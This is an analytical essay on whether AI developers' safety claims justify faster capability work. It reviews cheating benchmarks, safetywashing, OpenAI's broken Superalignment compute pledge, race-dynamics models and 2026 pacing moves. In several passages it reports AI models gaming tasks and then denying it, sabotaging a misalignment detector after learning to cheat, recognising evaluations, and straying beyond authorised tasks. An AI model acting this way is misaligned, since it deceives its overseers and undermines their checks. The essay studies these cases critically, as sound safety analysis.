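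The models do not seem to lack understanding either. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models knew their behaviour was not what users wanted, and disavowed cheating when asked about it. In one *CheatBench* run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action.

I think capability explains little of the spread in Gray Swan's results, though a proper test would compare each model's cheating rate with a capability score, as Ren and colleagues did. This matters for premise 1 because if one developer's model cheats half the time and a rival's cheats 4% of the time, the rival has shown that a low rate is possible with today's capability, and the first developer needs better training methods.

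A model that rarely cheats can still be risky. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. At 0.8% per opportunity, an agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, if each is independent. The harm from each case may also grow. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. This is compatible with AISI's finding, because AISI measured how often models tried to cheat. If the next model cheats half as often but does three times as much damage each time, the expected damage goes up by 50%.

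### What a high correlation does and doesn't prove

A safety benchmark whose scores rise with capability can still measure something important. If a model gives fewer wrong answers about medicines, patients are safer, whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger training run. So a high correlation with capability doesn't seem to prove that a benchmark is bad, just as Ren and colleagues say a low one doesn't prove that it is good.

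A supporter of faster capability work could even welcome their results, because if truthfulness improves as models become more capable, building more capable models is a way to make AI more truthful. I think this is right, but the gain would come without any special safety work, so the developer can't credit it to its safety research. Other developers' models would improve in the same way, which makes premise 3 harder to satisfy. The same increase in capability may also make other things worse. In the 2024 results, the stronger models were more truthful but also more sycophantic, and they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

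The correlations may also hide real safety work. Suppose the companies with the most computing power also spend the most on safety training. Their models would then be both more capable and safer, even if capability contributed nothing to safety. Ren and colleagues partly answer this objection with a second set of 27 base models, which had not yet been trained to act as chatbots. TruthfulQA scores still correlated with capability at 0.70, so safety training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Sycophancy got worse with capability among base models, with a correlation of −0.66.

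Some of the conclusions in "Safetywashing" go further than its data support. The paper reports that alignment correlates with capability, but it measures alignment with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which give higher scores to answers that people or AI judges like. Neither would reveal a hidden goal. The paper also finds that more capable models score much worse on weapons-knowledge safety, but that result was close to inevitable because the benchmark is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed.

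They also argue that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged capability work, because researchers test them on GPQA and QuALITY. Both are capability benchmarks, but a debate experiment can still use them to measure what debate adds, because it compares a judge's accuracy with and without debate while the judge's general knowledge stays the same. The criticism is much stronger when a developer compares two different models on the same questions.

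### Improvement at fixed capability

A developer should therefore show that a model became safer without becoming more capable. The simplest way is to apply the safety method to one copy of a model, leave another copy unchanged, and compare the two on safety and general ability. Chen and colleagues' experiments with automated alignment research roughly followed this design.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes another example, from Anthropic's work on reward hacking. Researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks. The model learned to cheat and also began to deceive people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it tried to sabotage the work by producing a weaker tool for detecting misalignment.

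The researchers then changed the instructions the model received during training. Strictly forbidding cheating made the wider misbehaviour worse, while allowing cheating greatly reduced the deception and sabotage. This is probably because a model with permission to cheat does not learn to see itself as breaking rules. The model's underlying capability can't explain much of the difference, because the runs differed mainly in the wording of an instruction. The experiment was artificial, and the method doesn't stop the cheating itself, but the result is still much better evidence of a safety gain than a higher score for a larger model.

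Developers usually announce improvements from one generation to the next, which makes such a clean comparison impossible. Outsiders can still estimate how much of the gain the trend in capability would predict. For example, the old and new models in the developer's announcement at the start of this section could be D and E in the invented table. The best-fitting straight line through the table's five models rises by about 0.63 points of truthfulness for each point of capability. E scores 10 points higher than D on capability, so the line predicts a rise in truthfulness of about 6 points. The actual rise was 14 points, and better safety training or chance may explain the other 8 or so. The line is very uncertain with only five models, but a developer with many past models could do the same calculation more reliably.

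Safety gains deserve more credit when they go against the usual effect of greater capability. In August 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5 had improved substantially on sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse. A more capable model would probably have made fewer factual errors anyway. But in Ren and colleagues' data, sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so a reduction in sycophancy is more likely to reflect deliberate work.

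Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of holding the model fixed will last, because image recognition researchers once used safety metrics that controlled for general ability and later drifted away from them. They would prefer benchmarks that rule out the problem by design, as calibration error does. That is probably wise for a whole research field, where nobody can enforce a norm. A funder or regulator can enforce one by refusing to count a gain until the developer has run the comparison. It should also choose some of the tests itself. GPT-6 Astra's rates on two cheating benchmarks were so different that a developer could gain a lot by picking the more flattering one.

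### When the purpose is in question

Ren and colleagues describe three ways in which capability work gets labeled as safety work: a safety team or a well-known safety researcher did it, a company wants to look responsible, or researchers want money from a funder that cares about safety. None of these requires anyone to lie. A researcher can sincerely think of a project as safety work because the rest of the team does.

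Work done for mixed purposes can still be useful. RLHF, for example, helped both ChatGPT and alignment research. The purpose matters mainly because it helps predict what a company will do when safety and profit conflict. Premise 5 depends on that choice, because someone has to decide how much of K goes to safety.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known test case. In July 2023, OpenAI publicly pledged to give it 20% of the company's secured computing power over four years, and the chief scientist co-led the team. This is about as favourable a start as a safety project inside a company can expect.

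The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into broader research. A few days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen sources who said the team never received what the company had promised. According to Quartz, which summarised Kahn's report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and the team's computing budget never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment.

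A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of the company's compute, according to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. This figure is not directly comparable with the pledge, which was based on the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023. On the most generous reading, the 20% was a total for all four years, which would be 5% of the 2023 amount each year if spread evenly. A share of 1–2% would still fall short of that unless OpenAI's total compute had grown several times over in the team's ten months.

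The number of people working on the problem also fell. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, August 2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, according to a former researcher.

### What a broken pledge is evidence of

Even a company that meant the pledge could easily have acted as OpenAI did. ChatGPT had created enormous demand for the same chips, and the people who made the promise may have lost influence or changed their minds. So OpenAI's conduct doesn't prove that the pledge was safety-washing, in the sense of a promise it never meant to keep.

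Suppose a sincere company would break such a pledge 60% of the time, and an insincere one 90% of the time. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should raise the probability of insincerity from 50% to only 60% after seeing the pledge broken (0.9/(0.9 + 0.6)). The numbers are invented, but if sincere companies often break such pledges, a broken pledge is weak evidence about motives. The case therefore only slightly supports Yudkowsky and Soares's inference that companies which kept pushing were never building AI just for alignment.

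Premise 5 is about what people will do with K, whatever their reasons. A company that will give safety enough resources should usually keep a specific promise to do so. Suppose it keeps such a promise 80% of the time, while a company that won't give safety enough resources keeps one only 10% of the time. If we start with a 50% chance that a company will give safety enough resources, a broken promise lowers that chance to 18% (0.2/(0.2 + 0.9)).

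So the same event can be weak evidence about sincerity but strong evidence about future conduct. An employee deciding whether to join a safety team might care about both, but a funder or regulator mostly needs to know about conduct.

This evidence has limits. The accounts of the compute come largely from unnamed people close to the team, who may have resented losing out. Superalignment was also only part of OpenAI's safety work, and some of its projects continued elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's leadership and priorities may have changed in the more than two years since. The evidence about other laboratories is weaker still, although they face much the same competition for chips. Sacrifices, such as Anthropic's recent decision to delay training its next model, are a better sign of commitment than promises.

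### How much of the new capability goes to safety

The best evidence for premise 5 would be current figures on how laboratories divide their staff, compute and AI labour between safety and other work. There seem to be no public figures for 2025 or 2026 that allow a fair comparison. Their absence is a problem for the safety-needs argument, because a developer that says it needs K for safety could easily disclose what share of its existing models' work goes to safety.

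AI labour is the most important of the three, because K is supposed to do the work. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them on safety, and its new model adds as much labour as another 4,000. If 2% of the model's time goes to safety, that is equivalent to 80 more safety researchers:

| Share of AI labour given to safety | Growth in safety labour | Growth in other labour |
|---|---|---|
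| 2% | 1.8 times | 5.4 times |
| 10% | 5 times | 5 times |
| 20% | 9 times | 4.6 times |

If the company keeps its current 10% share, safety and capability labour grow at the same rate. If it gives safety 2% of the new labour, the capability side gains three times as much in relative terms. A developer can therefore truthfully report that AI has nearly doubled its safety effort while safety falls further behind capabilities. Labour is only one input to research, so these figures don't translate directly into *s* and *c*, but they show why the share of new labour given to safety matters more than the announcement that AI is doing safety work.

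Any such figure needs a definition of safety work that the company can't stretch. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests might count, and so might almost any work with human feedback. Ren and colleagues' point about labels applies here, since a company could raise its safety share just by renaming a team. Separate totals for named projects would be harder to inflate than a single percentage.

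A better version of the Superalignment pledge should state whether the promised share is of the compute the company has when it makes the promise or of what it has each year, and how much the team should receive by what date. An outside auditor should be able to see the allocation. The company could also agree not to start its next large training run until the safety team has received its share, so that a shortage of chips delays the product as well as the safety work.

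## What will rivals do?

Premise 6 also covers the danger from rivals' reactions. If our developer trains its stronger model and starts to win customers with it, rivals may start their own training runs sooner or shorten their safety tests, and they may learn from the new model how to build a similar one. They may also copy the developer's safety practices if customers and staff like them.

Holding back is hard for any one company. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that every week a company waits, a rival can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. So even if every company thinks a slowdown would make AI safer, each may refuse to go first. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. In July 2026, 1,224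 employees of frontier companies signed a letter describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking the US government to help develop ways of pacing the whole field (quoted in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

### Teams that can cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work builds on. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team can thus make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions.

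A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Cutting corners is not worthwhile as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without inviting a challenge, so

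*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is greater than *e*

If enmity is 0.8 and the leader has a small lead of 0.1, its safety level is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 and the chance of disaster is 87.5%. With a large lead of 0.6, its safety level is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. The other team would then have to cut its own safety to 0.15 to win, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.15. It can expect the same payoff by letting the leader win (0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15), so it gains nothing by cutting safety.

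The same gain in capability can make disaster less or more likely, depending on who makes it. If the leader starts 0.1 ahead and gains another 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 87.5% to 25%. If a follower starts 0.6 behind and gains 0.5, the chance rises from 25% to 87.5%. Overtaking the leader can also reduce safety. If a follower starts 0.3 behind and gains 0.5, it ends up 0.2 ahead, and the winner's safety level falls from 0.375 to 0.25. So the model supports building faster for a developer that already leads, or for one that expects to end up with a bigger lead than the current leader has.

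With *µ* = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster, averaged over random capabilities, is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to 42% and 67%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams, sharing technology and merging projects. When capability matters more (a higher *µ*), teams also have less incentive to cut corners and everyone is safer, but *µ* depends mostly on the technology.

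Their most surprising result is that knowing less about capabilities can make the race safer. In the two-team case with maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is only 50% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives the leader a reason to take risks. But Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, mention a later model in which publishing capabilities usually reduces the risk. The exception is a very hostile race that a team can almost certainly win by cutting corners. We should therefore be slow to conclude that a developer's openness about its progress is dangerous or helpful.

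Two assumptions matter most when a developer applies the model to itself. First, the model assumes that all the teams want the same things, so the leader is safer only because it is ahead, and a careless company with the same lead would be just as safe. In practice, a company might use its lead to earn more money or to get further ahead. Second, the model leaves out time, so a push by the leader only widens the gap. A real push also brings powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time for safety work.

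### When a follower gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead always makes the winner safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that it can also make the winner less safe, in a preliminary paper about races between states, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In their model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. Each can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A disaster harms both states and is worse for each than losing the race.

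If enmity is moderate or the follower's technology is poor, the follower waits. Catching up then raises the danger, as in the earlier model. But if enmity is high and the follower's technology is good enough to give it a real chance, the follower gambles on a version it barely understands. Catching up then lets the follower get the same performance more safely, so the danger falls.

Under some further conditions, the outcome depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the weaker technology decides the race, either by winning it or by causing a disaster. If this product is no more than twice the risk of disaster from a cautious deployment, both sides wait until the technology is safe. Above that level, a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one, until the product passes a second, higher threshold and the unequal race becomes more dangerous. For example, if a cautious deployment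 has a 1% risk of disaster and enmity is 0.5, both sides wait as long as the weaker technology has at most a 4% chance of deciding the race.

The two papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what a follower can do. In Armstrong and colleagues' full-information case, the leader can set its safety level just low enough that a challenge isn't worthwhile. In the later model, a follower can win with some luck, so it may try even when it is well behind. A developer who wants a commanding lead should therefore ask how its rivals, and their governments, would behave if they thought they were about to lose.

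Stafford and colleagues also show how safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, neither side deploys its most powerful version before the technology is mastered if doing so carries a risk of more than about 20%. If researchers reduce this risk to 16%, both sides always deploy it, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Further improvements then lower the overall risk. When enmity is high, states may deploy the powerful version anyway, so making it safer is more likely to help.

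In this model, knowledge grows at a fixed rate, so neither side can choose to do research faster. We can use the model to work out when rivals might deploy a technology too early, but not whether a developer should build its next AI system sooner.

### Subsidising the careful developer

A funder might accept all this and still want to help the most careful company get ahead. Jensen and colleagues studied a similar choice, in which someone can make computing power cheaper for one developer or for all of them. Each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are

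*s* = *A* *X*<sup>*α*</sup> / *p*<sup>*θ*</sup>

Here *X* is the computing power it spends on safety, *p* is its performance, *A* is how productive safety spending is, and *α* is how quickly safety improves with spending. The most important term is *θ*, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, and that a developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster. If it doubles the computing power it spends on both, that chance falls to about 74% when *θ* is 2 and rises to about 83% when *θ* is 0.5. Cheaper computing power for everyone therefore makes a disaster more likely if safety gets harder fast enough as AI improves, and less likely otherwise.

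If one developer gets a large enough subsidy, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%, because its rivals can no longer compete and the developer can focus on safety. A smaller subsidy may do harm by intensifying the race without ending it. The result for large subsidies assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer strictly holds if developers also value performance for its own sake, as a company that sells AI does.

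They also compared subsidies for more and less careful developers, where a careful developer is one that believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is better than subsidising its rival as long as the rival is careless enough. If the careful developer is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy often reduces safety. And if losing developers can also cause a disaster, even a large difference in beliefs doesn't guarantee that subsidising the careful one is better.

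The answer also depends on what "careful" means. If it means treating a disaster as worse, it is often better to subsidise the less careful developer, because the careful one gives up less safety to compete. All the developers in the model want to win, and value safety only because a disaster would lose them the prize. A developer that cared only about safety would behave differently. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer at many settings but did not prove them, so a funder should treat them as reasons to doubt the intuition that backing the more careful developer is safer. Being a bit more careful than its competitors is not enough to justify funding a company.

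### The doomed climber

Stafford and colleagues found that safety improvements sometimes lead people to take more risk. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, take this idea much further. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall, and who asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it would be wrong to give it to her. Their argument about AI has the same form:

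1. AI will fail at some point, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. The argument doesn't apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for instance, does not make them more dangerous later.

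Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. One comes from optimists, who reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and institutions. They add that random damage takes none of the precision that near-perfect safety requires. AI could also help with safety, but even if its powers to protect and to harm stay evenly matched, harm will sometimes get ahead by chance, and later lapses will be worse.

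Another reply is that people can limit the damage when AI fails, which would undermine the second premise. This reply faces the same obstacles, and some damage is irreversible. But Cappelen and colleagues accept that a measure can both prevent failures and reduce the damage they cause. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she slipped, so they could be worth having even if she climbed higher.

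The remaining replies object to the focus on the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to kill everyone in a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack 15 times as deadly, because the town is now the first target, but it reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree that we should save the village. They doubt that the AI case is so simple, because a small disaster might prompt measures that prevent a larger one. AI that looks safe might also attract more funding, which would bring the final disaster forward.

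This argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose that an AI failure would cause 1 unit of harm without a safety measure and 2 units with it. If the measure only postpones the failure, it doubles the harm. If it also has a 60% chance of preventing failure permanently, the expected harm is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 units, and the measure is worthwhile. At 50%, the expected harm is the same with or without the measure. Bottlenecks and chance fluctuations are good reasons to doubt that a measure will be this effective, but they do not show that failure is certain whatever people do.

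Limiting how powerful AI systems may become is also a safety measure, because it reduces the damage a failure could do. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research as a possible implication of their view. So the argument doesn't support a developer that wants to go faster with fewer precautions.

This argument is a bigger problem for the safety-needs argument than for ordinary safety work. The third premise is debatable for many safety measures, because something like a better lock on a data centre need not make anyone's AI more powerful. But training a stronger model for the sake of safety makes AI more powerful by design, so the developer has to show that the model will make a serious failure much less likely or much less harmful.

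Small failures can also be useful. Last summer's attack on Hugging Face was far below Cappelen and colleagues' threshold, but it helped persuade Amodei that the industry should slow down. People can learn from such warnings without deliberately leaving out safety measures.

### The case for a careful developer at the frontier

These models leave out the possibility that a careful developer could change what its rivals want or the rules they all follow. This is the main point of the strategy Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". The company is supposed to show that responsible practices are possible, and then put other companies at a disadvantage if they don't adopt them. He says the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

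Amodei's best example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and detailed reports about risk help the public oversee the industry.

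The strategy had a fairly clear success in 2026. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, similar to what its employees have. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon said they supported Amodei's proposals, and that OpenAI made the same promise about evaluators. A White House accord later advocated similar steps. But Mowshowitz writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has provided the full access it promised, because such access is expensive and would expose trade secrets.

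Amodei also wants to influence the law. He proposes requiring risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators for all frontier developers, along with limits on how fast AI can improve itself. A company that builds frontier models is probably more credible when it says such rules are workable, but it also has a commercial interest in what they require.

A company may not have to be in the lead to have this influence. Amodei thinks the strategy still works to some extent for companies that aren't, and Mowshowitz points out that a company can pursue it from second or joint first place. If so, the strategy is an argument for staying near the frontier, not for moving it forward.

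A careful company may also make the race more respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried. Shapira argues that if even they are building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". This effect is hard to measure, but it would work through the same reputation that is supposed to spread good practices.

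The more general objection is that every developer can say it is the careful one. Suppose three companies each believe this about themselves, though at most one can be right, and each speeds up its work by three months to stay ahead of the others. Their relative positions don't change, so the leader is no safer by Armstrong and colleagues' formula, but powerful AI arrives three months sooner.

The companies may still differ in how careful they are. On Gray Swan's tracker, models from different developers cheated at very different rates. But a company's opinion of its own carefulness is weak evidence, and outsiders can learn more from the sacrifices it makes.

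### Restraint in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held something back this year. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, reportedly because it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

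Rodriguez writes that OpenAI had earlier paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, after finding that its new Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But the testers found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and told OpenAI they couldn't say whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway, so the company was evidently willing to accept some delay, but not to wait until the testers were satisfied.

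Anthropic held back at an earlier stage of development. On 30 November, Amodei announced a training delay of at least six weeks, mainly to give the company time to improve the next model's alignment and protect it from theft. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety.

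Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start. But Anthropic had told investors in October, in its stock market listing documents, that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

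It is less clear what Anthropic lost through the delay. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Holding back the Mythos model from February to June may have been a bigger sacrifice. Amodei said it probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead.

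The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results:

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for capability research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
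| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60–90 days, as Amodei wants the law to require | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. The estimates for waiting periods have wide ranges and assume that developers observe the waits throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

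The delay to training has little effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, so it slows the process by which each model helps build the next. The effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

### Is speeding up the mirror image of slowing down?

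Two or three days is about 5–7% of six weeks. If the estimate is roughly right, a single developer can't give the world much more time by postponing one training run. The delay may still be worthwhile, because Anthropic gets six weeks to improve its security before it has a stronger model to protect. Anthropic may also lose less than six weeks of its lead, since its research continues.

If speeding up by six weeks made as little difference as slowing down by six weeks, it would be as harmless as a developer might claim, and it would also do very little for safety research. But speeding up can have a larger effect than slowing down, especially when the leader does it. Suppose company A will build a dangerous system in 12 months and company B in 13.

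| Choice | First dangerous system | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down by three months | Month 13 (B) | One month later |
| A speeds up by three months | Month 9 (A) | Three months sooner |
| B slows down by three months | Month 12 (A) | None |
| B speeds up by three months | Month 10 (B) | Two months sooner |

B limits how much time A can add by slowing down, but nothing similar limits how much time A can remove by speeding up. The example assumes that neither company reacts to the other.

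Followers learn from leaders by training on the outputs of their models, copying methods they have shown to work, and sometimes stealing secrets. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is 6 to 7 months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't learn from US developers in these ways. So when a leader slows down, its followers probably slow down somewhat too, and the slowdown gains more time than the table suggests. A leader that speeds up also helps its followers speed up. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down with less risk to its lead than many people think.

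The estimate of two or three days covers one training run and assumes no change in the pace of research. If a developer changes that pace by buying more chips, hiring more researchers or using new models sooner to develop their successors, the estimates for waiting periods are a better guide, and they are several times larger.

Rivals' reactions may add to the difference, because rivals can answer a push by speeding up on their own but may not trust a slowdown enough to join it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a recent model of a race between two sides, in which losing control of AI can do more damage than losing the race. The model has four possible outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In the last case, a greater fear of catastrophe stops the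 follower from sprinting, but a smaller supply of chips does not.

The leading American companies look most like the two sides that would both pause if they trusted each other. Their chief executives have endorsed the idea of pacing, and many of their employees have asked for tools to make it possible. Some forms of coordination between them may be illegal without government support, as Amodei acknowledges in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Governments have been less receptive. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

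Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Both want more time than a single company can provide, and neither thinks the small effect of a six-week delay is a reason to go faster.
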